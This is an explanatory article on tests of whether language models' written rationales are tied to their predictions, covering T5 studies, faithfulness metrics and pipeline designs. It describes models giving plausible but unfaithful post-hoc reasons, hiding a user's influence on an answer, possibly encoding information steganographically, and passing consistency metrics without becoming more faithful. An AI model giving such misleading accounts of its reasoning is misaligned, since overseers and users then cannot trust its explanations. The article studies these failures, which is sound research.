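# Sanity checks on whether a model's stated reasons are tied to its predictions

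## Models that give an answer and a reason

Some language models answer each question with a prediction and a sentence or two giving a reason for it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) call the prediction a label, whether it is an answer choice or a category, and the reason a rationale. People want rationales so that they can inspect a single decision, for example to debug a model or to judge whether to rely on its answer. A rationale helps with that only if it is connected to how the model arrived at its label, and a model can learn to write fluent rationales that aren't. Sanity checks on rationales test for this connection.

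In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) proposed two early checks and ran them on T5, a text-to-text network from Google. One question was "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The model correctly answered "have fun" and gave the rationale "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do".

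The question comes from a dataset presented in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), where the human annotator's rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." That rationale adds knowledge about the world, while the T5 sentence does little more than put the label in a template that would fit almost any question. Rajani and colleagues' model, which predates the T5 model, wrote several sentences of the same form, including "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing".

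### Picked words and free text

An extractive rationale consists of words or phrases copied from the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations in *Teach Me to Explain* and called this kind a highlight. A good highlight is short and is enough on its own to predict the label. A stricter standard also requires it to contain all the evidence for the label. Highlights suit a film review labelled "negative" that includes the words "the acting was terrible", because those words give the reason for the label. A free-text rationale may use any words, whether or not they appear in the input.

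Questions that require outside knowledge need free-text explanations. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) give the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. The task is to work out who "they" are. The answer is the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, which the sentence doesn't state. Likewise, in the hamburger question, a reader can underline "hamburger with friends", but underlining cannot express that such meals are usually enjoyable.

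Rajani and colleagues had annotators highlight words in each question and write a free-text rationale, then trained a classifier to answer from one or the other. Without the question, the classifier reached 53.0% accuracy from highlights and 84.5% from free text. With the question added, it reached 70.0% and 89.8%. These figures overstate how much of the free text's advantage is knowledge, because the annotators knew the correct answer and 58% of their rationales contain it. When Rajani and colleagues used only rationales that shared no word with any answer choice, accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 63.8% for a classifier that had no rationales.

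### Two datasets

The T5 study used two collections of questions with human rationales. One was *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds rationales to an existing set of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels for the relation between them. If a man leans over a pickup truck, it follows that he is touching a truck (entailment). If an adult holds a stick, the adult cannot be empty-handed (contradiction). If a woman stands behind a child in a swing, she may or may not be a mother playing with her daughter (neutral). For the last pair, the annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

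The training set has about 549,000 pairs. Annotators saw the gold (correct) label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote a rationale that had to make sense without the pair. Camburu and colleagues graded a sample of 1,000 rationales by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%.

CoS-E, a dataset by Rajani and colleagues, adds rationales to multiple-choice questions about common sense. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training items with three answer choices each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five. The choices change from question to question. Version 1.0 alone contains 6,387 different answer options, so a model gets very few examples of each, whereas e-SNLI has many thousands of examples for each of its three labels.

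CoS-E is also noisier. Narang and colleagues found a question about what a girl thought boys had (the answer was "cooties") with the rationale "american horror comedy film directed". Wiegreffe and colleagues saw this noise in version 1.11 but not in version 1.0, so they reported results on both. Neither version has rationales for its test set, so they evaluated on the validation items, 950 in version 1.0 and 1,221 in version 1.11.

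### Five models built from T5

Wiegreffe and colleagues write I for the task input, O for the output label and R for the rationale. An arrow separates what a model receives from what it produces. For each dataset, they fine-tuned five separate copies of T5-Base, a version of T5 with 220 million parameters.

| Model | Receives, for the hamburger item | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| I→O | question and answer choices | label |
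| I→R | question and answer choices | rationale |
| R→O | rationale and answer choices | label |
| IR→O | question, answer choices and rationale | label |
| I→OR | question and answer choices | label, then rationale |

The last row is the joint model, also called self-rationalizing, which wrote the hamburger rationale quoted above. I→R and R→O form a pipeline in which the first model writes a rationale and the second predicts the label from it. R→O never receives the hamburger question, and on e-SNLI it receives only the rationale. The gap in accuracy between I→O and IR→O indicates how much a rationale adds to the input.

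The recipe for the joint model comes from Narang and colleagues. They put the word "explain" in front of the input and train the network to produce text in this format:

`[label] explanation: [rationale]`

T5 generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on the input and on every token before it. Training raises the probability of the human-annotated text. For the joint model this amounts to minimising the loss

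L = −log p(O | I) − log p(R | I, O)

The first term of the loss penalises a wrong label. The second penalises a rationale that differs from the human one, given the input and the label. Both terms adjust the same 220 million parameters, so the joint model is a multi-task model. Narang and colleagues could use T5's usual loss unchanged because it already sums over all the tokens in the target text.

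Camburu and colleagues had earlier trained a joint model with a separate component for each output and an explicit weight between the two losses:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(rationale)

They added the weight because a rationale has many words, which would otherwise make its loss far larger than the label's. They chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on validation data. The T5 recipe has no such weight. An e-SNLI rationale averages about 12 tokens and the label is one word, so most of the terms in the summed loss train the model to imitate human rationales. In both versions, the rationale's part of the loss rewards text that a person would have written for that label, regardless of what led the network to choose it.

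### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations, including heat maps, word scores and rationales, that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. In the paper's example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it gives the judge no reason to be suspicious. Models that learn from human-written rationales are prone to producing such explanations, since the training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

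Jacovi and Goldberg argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether a rationale looks right. A rater who could tell whether the rationale matched the model's process would already understand the process and would not need the rationale, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject gold labels as a measure of faithfulness, because a rationale for a wrong prediction can be faithful, and a test that rewards correct answers would penalize it.

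Explanations can help users make better decisions without reflecting what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more convincing highlights accompany correct answers, even though every highlight would misstate the basis for the model's answer.

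Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness to be measured in degrees rather than judged as yes or no. An explanation approximates the model's computation and leaves part of it out, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Much research at the time consisted of finding such counterexamples. The degree of faithfulness might vary by model and task (good enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or by region of the input space. Jacovi and Goldberg did not supply a scale. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

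Since nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, researchers test for its consequences, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind those tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently.

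Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that none of these holds for present language models. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed. The first two observations are reasons to repeat a test and to measure how much the answers vary without any intervention, but they don't make testing pointless. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that the third can be useful, because if an explanation attributes a label to certain words and the label stays the same without them, that is evidence against the explanation.

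### Answer first or reason first

Given an input I, the T5 joint model produces its label O before its rationale R, drawing O from p(O | I) and then R from p(R | I, O). A model can also reverse the order, drawing R from p(R | I) and then O from p(O | I, R). Sun's formulas for the two cases show that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, follows this second order.

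The order in which a model produces its label and rationale determines which links between them are possible. A link is explicit when one output is an input to the step that produces the other. If the label comes first, it can shape the rationale, but the text of the rationale cannot have influenced the label. The two may still be linked implicitly if they draw on the same internal computation, which only a test can establish. If the rationale comes first, the label step receives it as input, though the network may give it little weight.

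A reader cannot tell from a rationale whether the model produced it before or after the answer. Rajani and colleagues trained their generator both ways and found that the rationales were often identical or differed only in word order. People who saw the rationale without the question guessed the answer 42% of the time in both cases.

Current language models can give either the answer or the reason first, depending on the prompt. One prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) specifies an answer field followed by an explanation field, and another elicits a chain of thought. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders on two models of about 7 billion parameters that take both images and text. On items where the image contradicted the accompanying sentence, one of the models,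 Qwen-2.5-VL, had an F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) of 79.2% with the rationale first and 52.1% with the answer first. The two orders gave the same label on only 58.1% of those items. After fine-tuning on rationales in both orders, the scores were 87.4% and 88.4% respectively, and agreement rose to 93.5%.

If a model's label changes when it writes the rationale first, the rationale may have caused the change. Liang and colleagues treat such disagreement between the orders as a sign that rationales are not causally tied to predictions, but that reading is doubtful for the rationale-first case. Some of the disagreement may also be an artefact, because the rationale-first prompt produced more malformed output before fine-tuning, and a program could not reliably extract labels from it.

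Newer commercial models often generate other text before they give an answer or a reason. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its reasoning models produce internal reasoning tokens before they respond, and API users cannot read them. Some of these models accept a setting that turns this off, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* describes a similar stage in Claude models, where users receive a summary of the text. In the adaptive mode of recent versions, Claude may skip this stage on easy inputs at lower effort settings.

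When a user asks for a label followed by a rationale, a model that writes hidden text before responding may already have written the answer, the reason or both in that text. Any check carried over from T5, which produced the label directly from the input, has to allow for this hidden text, because the label and the rationale may both depend on it and an outside tester cannot read it in full.

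## Why a rationale must be tied to the prediction

When Narang and colleagues introduced the joint T5 model, they warned that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of describing what caused its prediction. They compared it with people, who also explain their decisions without fully knowing how they made them. To evaluate the rationales, they showed crowdworkers the input, the predicted label and the rationale for 100 items from each dataset, and asked whether the rationale supported the label. This evaluation could not have detected made-up reasons, because a made-up reason can also support the label.

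Wiegreffe and colleagues responded to the warning with a minimum requirement: rationales must be "implicitly or explicitly tied to the model's prediction". The argument for it has four steps:

1. A faithful rationale describes the process that produced the label.
2. If an unconnected process produced the rationale, the two can match only by luck.
3. Training one model on both tasks does not rule out unconnected processes.
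4. So anyone who wants to treat a rationale as faithful has to build a link into the model or test for one.

Step 1 is the definition of faithfulness, but the word "luck" in step 2 needs care. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, recall that researchers took a while to notice that a bias in the data for tasks like e-SNLI let a trained model predict the right label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Suppose a joint model works this way. It learned its rationales from annotators who did compare the two sentences, so it will write that an adult holding a stick cannot be empty-handed. This is true of the sentences, but it doesn't describe how the model chose its label, because the model didn't use the premise.

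Now suppose the model does compare the sentences, so the same rationale is accurate. If most items have one obvious reason for their label, the process that predicts the label and the process that writes the rationale could agree most of the time without being connected. But users couldn't rely on that agreement. If further training made the model predict labels from a shortcut, the rationales would stay the same, and someone checking them for shortcuts would find none. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) also points out that many items have several equally valid justifications, so a human-style rationale may give one reason while the network used another.

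Wiegreffe and colleagues give a simpler example from the OntoNotes collection. Its annotators labeled the same text for several tasks, such as identifying the meanings of words and finding phrases that refer to the same thing. A model that wrote rationales from the text alone would give the same rationale for every task, even though the reasons for the labels differ.

The only evidence for step 3 is that nothing prevents it. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that a large network with spare parameters could learn to imitate human rationales and predict labels equally well without using shared information for the two tasks. The training loss does not penalise this. The T5 recipe also lets a developer mix in items that have a label but no rationale, by leaving the word "explain" out of the input, so the network can learn much of its labelling from those items. None of this shows that real networks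 keep the tasks separate. Both outputs depend on understanding the same input, which is a reason to expect some overlap, but the amount has to be measured for each model.

### Explicit and implicit links

The joint T5 model produces the label first, which creates an explicit link from label to rationale. But the network may give the label little weight when it generates the rationale, and the label carries little information. On e-SNLI the label is one of three words, so it carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The word "contradiction" determines what the rationale has to defend but contains no information about why the network chose it.

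Information about why the model chose a label must come through the network's internal computation. In a transformer such as T5, later steps can read the internal states from earlier steps, including the ones that produced the label. This design allows an implicit link between the label and the rationale but doesn't enforce one.

When a model writes its rationale first, its prediction may causally depend on that rationale. Siegel and colleagues call this dependence causal faithfulness. They use "explanatory faithfulness" for whether the rationale reflects the decision process, and this applies to rationales written before or after the prediction. A rationale could influence the prediction without reflecting the decision process. Siegel and colleagues mention steganography, where a text carries information in a hidden code. The prediction could then depend on the rationale without depending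 on anything a reader would understand from it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model writes its reasons by the same process as its predictions but has no access to information about that process. If they are right, even a strong implicit link between the two falls well short of introspection. They also hold that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the writing of the explanation, because asking for a reason can change the answer. This is compatible with requiring that the rationale be tied to the prediction. That requirement concerns influence in the other direction, from whatever produced the label to the rationale, and a model can meet it without the request changing its answer. Comparing labels with and without a request for reasons shows how much the request changes them.

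### A necessary condition

A rationale with no link to the prediction isn't faithful, except by the kind of coincidence described above. But a link doesn't guarantee that a rationale is faithful, so it is a necessary condition and not a sufficient one. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept this limit and call their experiments a necessary sanity check.

Other necessary conditions exist. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, start from the principle that a faithful rationale cannot support both a prediction and its negation. Their example is GPT-4 judging whether a hotel review is genuine. It offered virtually the same reason, the use of a lot of positive language, for calling the review truthful and for calling it deceptive. To measure the problem, they compare the odds of the label O with and without the rationale R, given the input I:

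C(R) = log [p(O | I, R) / p(not O | I, R)] − log [p(O | I) / p(not O | I)]

A positive score means the rationale makes the label more likely. If it raises the label's probability from 60% to 75%, for instance, the odds go from 1.5 to 3 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. On hotel and product reviews, Zhao and Daumé found that 62% to 86% of rationales from three families of open models (Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5) were inconsistent by this measure. They conclude on logical grounds that those rationales are unfaithful.

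A faithful rationale can still get a low score. The principle concerns what a rationale supports, while the score measures how much the model's label probabilities change when the rationale is added to the prompt. If the added text has little effect on the model, any rationale will get a low score, even an accurate one. Every practical check has a similar gap between the condition it tests for and what it measures, so some faithful rationales will fail.

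Unfaithful rationales can also pass faithfulness tests. One common test inserts a word into the input and, if the label changes, looks for that word in the new rationale. Siegel and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect score by copying the entire input as its rationale, since the copy would always include the inserted word. They found a mild version of this in Llama-2's rationales for a set of common-sense questions. The rationales often mentioned words that had changed the answer, because they repeated most of the question whether or not the words mattered.

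### Three hard cases

The hamburger rationale from the T5 study, "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do", easily meets the requirement. If the model had answered "indigestion", a rationale built on the same template would have named indigestion instead, so the text depends on the label about as strongly as any text could. But a reader who already has the label learns nothing from the rationale about how the model reached its answer. The rationale hardly describes that process, so it isn't a false account of it. The requirement cannot exclude rationales like this, and a test that gives higher scores for dependence on the label will score them highly. Detecting them requires a separate check on what the rationale adds to the label.

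A rationale that defends the label after the fact is more dangerous. Zhao and Daumé elicited rationales by putting the model's answer in the prompt and asking for the main reasons why the review was truthful or deceptive, depending on the answer. A model can give reasons for whichever answer the prompt contains, so the rationale is tied to the label but may have nothing to do with what produced the label. Siegel and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization.

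Such a defence can also come before the label. In a toy example from Parcalabescu and Frank, a user asks whether 3! (the factorial, 1 × 2 × 3) equals 3 or 6, and suggests 3. The model writes that 3! = 3 and picks that answer. The reasoning is tied to the answer, but both follow the user's suggestion, which the reasoning never mentions. The tie helps to hide the suggestion's influence, and readers are poor at noticing such problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the predictions were wrong.

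In the third case, the two outputs appear linked but are not. Suppose one network predicts labels and a separate one writes rationales. Half the items are easy, and on those each network's output stays the same 90% of the time when the input is slightly disturbed. On the hard half, each output stays the same 30% of the time. Nothing connects the networks, so their outcomes on any given item are independent. Even so, both outputs stay the same or both change on 82% of the easy items and 58% of the hard ones, which is 70% overall.

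A tester who knew only that each output survives 60% of the time would expect unconnected networks to match on 52% of items. The extra 18 points would look like evidence of a link, but they come entirely from the difference in difficulty. Wiegreffe and colleagues reasonably count it as a failure when only one of the two outputs is stable. Matching outcomes are much weaker evidence of a link, because difficult inputs disrupt most of what a network does. Comparing items of similar difficulty removes the effect in this example, because the match rate within each half is exactly what we would expect from independent outputs.

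### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank object to the whole family of tests. Most of the tests change the input and check whether the model's answer and stated reason still fit together, without examining how the network produced either one. In their view, this measures self-consistency. A model could have learned to imitate answers and reasons through different internal processes, which may not even share parameters, and still look consistent from outside. A model could also use shared parameters and give an answer and a reason that contradict each other.

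They add that a favourable verdict is only temporary, because consistent behaviour may just mean that nobody has found the edit that breaks it. They compare testing behaviour to a police officer having to question a suspect for hours, and contrast it with using a lie detector, which measures signals that are hard to suppress, such as blood pressure. They think inspecting the model's parameters would not settle the question either, since nobody has established how much the parameters behind the prediction and the rationale can differ before the rationale stops being faithful.

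As evidence, they compared eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 items from each task. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2-7b's rationales judged faithful ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, hardly reacted to any of the edits that the tests made to its step-by-step reasoning. It therefore scored 100% on tests that count an unchanged answer as a pass, such as rewording the reasoning, and 0% on tests that count it as a failure, such as replacing the reasoning with dots. Its accuracy on the task was 37%, only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing.

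This is good evidence that the tests don't all measure the same thing. It is weaker evidence that none of them is relevant to faithfulness, since tests of different necessary conditions should disagree. Sun similarly treats current metrics as capturing different notions of faithfulness.

The thesis introduces FaithMATE, a framework for studying whether a model trained to score well on one metric also improves on others. It presents the framework as a way to compare metrics and treats none of them as definitive.

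Sharing parameters is different from being linked, so the point about parameters is less damaging than it first appears. The two T5 models in a pipeline have separate parameters, yet the label depends on the rationale because the second model reads it. In the joint model, both outputs can use every parameter, but that doesn't establish that the same input features drive both. The requirement is that information about how the label arose reaches the rationale, or that the label depends on the rationale's content. Contradictory outputs from shared parameters are consistent with this requirement, because a link is necessary for a rationale to be accurate but not sufficient.

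Siegel and colleagues answer the objection that changing a model's inputs reveals nothing about its internal workings. They argue that if editing part of the input shifts the model's output probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that part in that context, and a tester can check whether the rationale reflects this. They also doubt that internal tests are more reliable. Contrast Consistent Search, for example, was meant to use a network's activations to detect answers that the model internally represents as false, but later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a robust measurement may need both kinds of test.

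Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the label of self-consistency and make it the goal. They count a self-description as faithful if it is consistent with the model's behaviour. If a factor is decisive according to the model's reasoning, a tester can change that factor in the prompt and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. They concede that consistency alone does not guarantee transparency or honesty, and that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with answers so cautious that they never contradict anything.

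Parcalabescu and Frank grant that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness. They propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the reason. Because both sides agree that self-consistency is necessary, the objection doesn't defeat the case for testing. If faithful rationales nearly always pass a check, failing it is a reason to reject a rationale. The objection does mean that a pass shouldn't be reported as proof of faithfulness.

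### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should raise anyone's confidence depends mostly on how often unfaithful rationales pass as well. Let p be the probability that a rationale is faithful before the test, s the share of faithful rationales that pass, and u the share of unfaithful ones that pass. Bayes' rule gives

P(faithful | pass) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·u)

Suppose a rationale has a 50% prior probability of being faithful, and faithful rationales pass a test 95% of the time. If unfaithful rationales pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness to 0.475 / 0.875, or 54%. If unfaithful rationales pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 0.475 / 0.525, or 90%.

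| Unfaithful rationales that pass | Probability of faithfulness after a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

When 80% of unfaithful rationales pass, a pass raises the probability that a rationale is faithful by four points, and a fail lowers it by 30. A weak check can therefore be worth running for its failures. In the top row, both kinds of rationale pass 95% of the time, so neither result carries any information despite the high pass rate.

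Passing several weak tests raises confidence slowly. With tests like the 80% test, moving from even odds to 90% would take 13 passes in a row, even if the tests were independent. Real tests are rarely independent, because a flaw such as shared difficulty can let the same unfaithful rationale pass several of them.

The starting probability matters too. If only one rationale in ten is faithful, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness to 12% on the 80% test and 51% on the 10% test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some reason to start higher for current models. In that study, other models tried to predict a model's behaviour with and without its self-explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. They evidently carry information about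 how a model decides, but they can improve predictions without describing the actual process, so these gains don't translate directly into a value for p.

The pass rates of 80% and 10% are made up for illustration, and published checks seldom include real ones. A loose threshold raises u, and Parcalabescu and Frank suspect that loosely defined thresholds may partly explain why T5 passed the checks by Wiegreffe and colleagues. A null model, built without the link between rationale and prediction, can show how often unlinked rationales pass.

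*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures a similar quantity, diagnosticity, which is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one it is paired with. The 80% test would do poorly on such pairs. If its results for the two explanations in each pair are independent, it would favour the faithful one in 19% of pairs and the unfaithful one in 4%, and give both the same result in the remaining 77%.

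Training can change u, the pass rate for unfaithful rationales, after someone has measured it. Zhao and Daumé used their consistency score as a training signal, teaching models to prefer rationales that scored well, and consistency improved by 43.1% to 292.3%. They also measured faithfulness, by how well the rationales helped a second model learn to imitate the first, and found gains of 1.5% to 9.7%. The percentages are on different scales, so comparing them proves little by itself. But a model that has learned to produce high-scoring rationales may pass more often without becoming more faithful, and a value of u measured before that training no longer applies.

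## Building the link into the model

A developer who doesn't want to rely on tests alone can build an explicit link into the model. Four designs do this:

| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then label from the rationale alone (I→R;R→O) | The rest of the input can affect the label only through the rationale | The rationale has to contain everything the label depends on |
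| Rationale, then label from input and rationale (I→R;IR→O) | The label step receives the rationale | The label step may ignore it |
| One rationale for every possible label, then a choice | Each label has a rationale before the choice | It suits only a small, fixed set of labels |
| Label, then rationale from input and label (I→O;IO→R) | The rationale step receives the label | The rationale cannot have affected the label |

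### Label from the rationale alone

Wiegreffe and colleagues built an I→R;R→O pipeline from two T5 models. The first reads the question or sentence pair and generates a rationale, and the second predicts the label from the rationale alone. Together they have 440 million parameters, twice as many as the joint model. Researchers call such pipelines "faithful by construction", an idea that comes from work on extractive rationales. If a classifier receives only the words "the acting was terrible", the rest of the film review cannot have influenced its label.

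This guarantee covers only the last step, from rationale to label. The rationale generator has to choose an answer, at least implicitly, before it can write a reason for it. The label predictor may simply extract that answer from the text, and how the generator chose it remains unknown.

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes an extreme version of this problem in models that copy their rationales from the input. When the word selector and the classifier are trained together, the selector can signal the label through the kind of word it picks, and the classifier then does no significant reasoning. The T5 pipeline is less exposed to this because its generator was trained only to imitate human rationales, which did not reward it for encoding the label. Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the problem by training their classifier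 on the whole text, while the same model learns to mark the words that matter for each class. The label therefore doesn't depend on the marked words, so their design gives up the explicit link.

The I→R;R→O pipeline also relies on the sufficiency assumption, that a rationale alone is enough to predict the label. Free-text rationales often fail this because people write them to complement the question. For example, the label predictor has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" based on "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", without seeing the question. In an example from Camburu and colleagues, "A woman is not a person" could support contradiction or entailment, depending on the sentence pair.

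To test the assumption, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one label predictor on human rationales alone and another on both human rationales and the input. They also ran the rationale-only predictor on rationales from the joint model and from the pipeline's generator. The table gives the percentage of gold labels each predictor got right.

| What the label predictor reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
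|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale and input | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Human rationale alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Joint model's rationale alone | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Pipeline's rationale alone | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |

With human rationales, adding the input raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E v1.11. The gain on e-SNLI is probably small because its annotators had to write rationales that made sense without the sentence pair. Some of the gain on v1.11 probably comes from bad rationales, since that version is noisy and its rationales average only 7 tokens, against 13 in v1.0. The gain on v1.0 is better evidence that a good rationale can be insufficient on its own.

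The predictor recovered more labels from the joint model's rationales than from the pipeline's, by 8.53 points on v1.0. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as support for their view that a rationale should depend on the predicted label as well as the input. But the joint model writes its label first and can repeat it in the rationale, as it did for the hamburger question, which makes the label easy to recover. The result is good evidence that the pipeline's generator often failed to work out the right answer, but much weaker evidence that the joint model gives better reasons.

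### Label from the input and the rationale

If the label predictor also reads the input, the rationale no longer has to be sufficient for predicting the label. The next table compares the label accuracy of the T5 designs, in percent. The last row is calculated from differences that Wiegreffe and colleagues published as part of their rationale quality score.

| Model | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
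|---|---|---|---|
| Label only (I→O) | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Joint model (I→OR) | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Pipeline, rationale alone (I→R;R→O) | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Pipeline, input and rationale (I→R;IR→O) | 89.32 | 57.05 | 48.98 |

The joint model scored 4.32 points lower than the label-only model on v1.0 and 6.14 points lower on v1.11. On e-SNLI it scored 0.14 points lower, or about 14 of the 9,824 test pairs, which is too few to count as a difference. The loss also seems to depend on details of training, because Narang and colleagues reached 59.4% on v1.11 with the same design. Both pipelines did worse than the joint model on all three datasets.

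Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*. They fine-tuned two open models of about 8 billion parameters to read investigators' reports and predict whether a death was an overdose, which official statistics can take months to confirm. One type of explanation is a set of template sentences for features that experts consider relevant, such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The other is a set of sentences that a smaller model extracts word for word from the report. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

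| Model | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Joint model, template sentences | 0.779 | 0.768 |
| Pipeline, report and template sentences | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| Pipeline, extracted sentences alone | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Pipeline, report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |

With Llama-3.1, the pipeline that read the report and the template sentences scored 0.812, compared with 0.779 for the joint model. Gupta and colleagues attribute the conflict with the T5 result to the label predictor's input. Their predictor reads the report, whereas the T5 pipeline they compare it with predicted from the rationale alone. Their Llama-3.1 results support this explanation, since the score dropped to 0.778 when the predictor read only extracted sentences. With Qwen3, though, the extracted sentences did about as well as the full report.

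The T5 pipeline stayed behind the joint model even when it could read the question, so access to the input can't be the whole explanation. Its label predictor was trained on human rationales, which are usually right, and then given generated ones that were often wrong. On v1.0 its accuracy was 90.42% with human rationales and 57.05% with generated ones, 12 points below a model that had no rationale. It had apparently learned to rely on rationales, so the wrong ones misled it. The overdose predictor was trained partly on template sentences based on features that Llama-3.1 had inferred, so its training data already included imperfect explanations. The two results are compatible if, to do well, a pipeline needs both access to the input and training that teaches the predictor how far to rely on an imperfect rationale.

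The template sentences raised the overdose pipeline's score by 0.001 over the label-only Llama-3.1 model, which scored 0.811. The pipeline's lead over the joint model is therefore not evidence that its labels depend on those sentences. The extracted sentences added more, 0.018 with Llama-3.1 and 0.065 with Qwen3, although all the facts in them are already in the report. They may help by singling out the evidence, by passing on the judgement of larger models, or both, since the extractor was trained on sentences chosen by three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters.

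A pipeline also lets an expert correct the explanation before the label predictor reads it. In one overdose that the system missed, the extractor had picked out only the statements that investigators found no illicit drugs and that the family knew of no drug use. An expert could have added the missing evidence. A joint model that writes its label first doesn't allow this kind of correction.

### A rationale for every label

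*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) uses a separate generator for each of the three labels in sentence-pair tasks like e-SNLI. Each generator writes a rationale for its label, and a predictor then chooses a label using those rationales. In the example of the adult who holds a stick, one generator writes a rationale for the adult being empty-handed, another for this being impossible, and the third for the premise leaving the matter open. No generator has to predict the label before writing its rationale, so the design removes the hidden decision that undermines the I→R;R→O pipeline.

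The method needs a separate generator for each label, so it becomes harder to use as the number of labels grows. Three generators are manageable for e-SNLI, but CoS-E v1.0 has almost as many answer options as training items, so each generator would have about one example to learn from.

This design also writes a rationale for every label in advance, so it can defend whichever label is chosen. The rationale is informative only if it affected the choice. Kumar and Talukdar therefore discuss faithfulness in terms of the decision's sensitivity to the rationales, and argue that developers need task-specific probes to establish it. For instance, if replacing the contradiction rationale with an unrelated sentence never changed the label, the predictor would be working from the sentence pair alone.

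### Ratings and reasons in recommender systems

Some recommender systems predict how many stars a user would give a hotel or film (the label) and write a sentence explaining why. Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023), in *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, argue that the explanation must agree with the predicted rating to be useful. They call this agreement coherence, and argue that the usual measures of text quality don't capture it.

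Models that jointly produce a prediction and an explanation often don't link the two. *Coherency Improved Explainable Recommendation via Large Language Model* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user gave a hotel one star because of its small, shallow pool. An older joint model called NRT predicted three stars and wrote "the bed was comfortable and the room was comfortable". Liu and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, in which the rating and the text share a hidden layer but the text generator never receives the rating.

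Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, point out that most reviews in the training data are positive and that imitation training favours common phrases, so a generator tends to write praise even when the predicted rating is low. Even a perfect imitation of a review may not match the predicted rating. In one of their examples, the predicted rating is two stars, but the sentence from the user's review is "the staff was very good".

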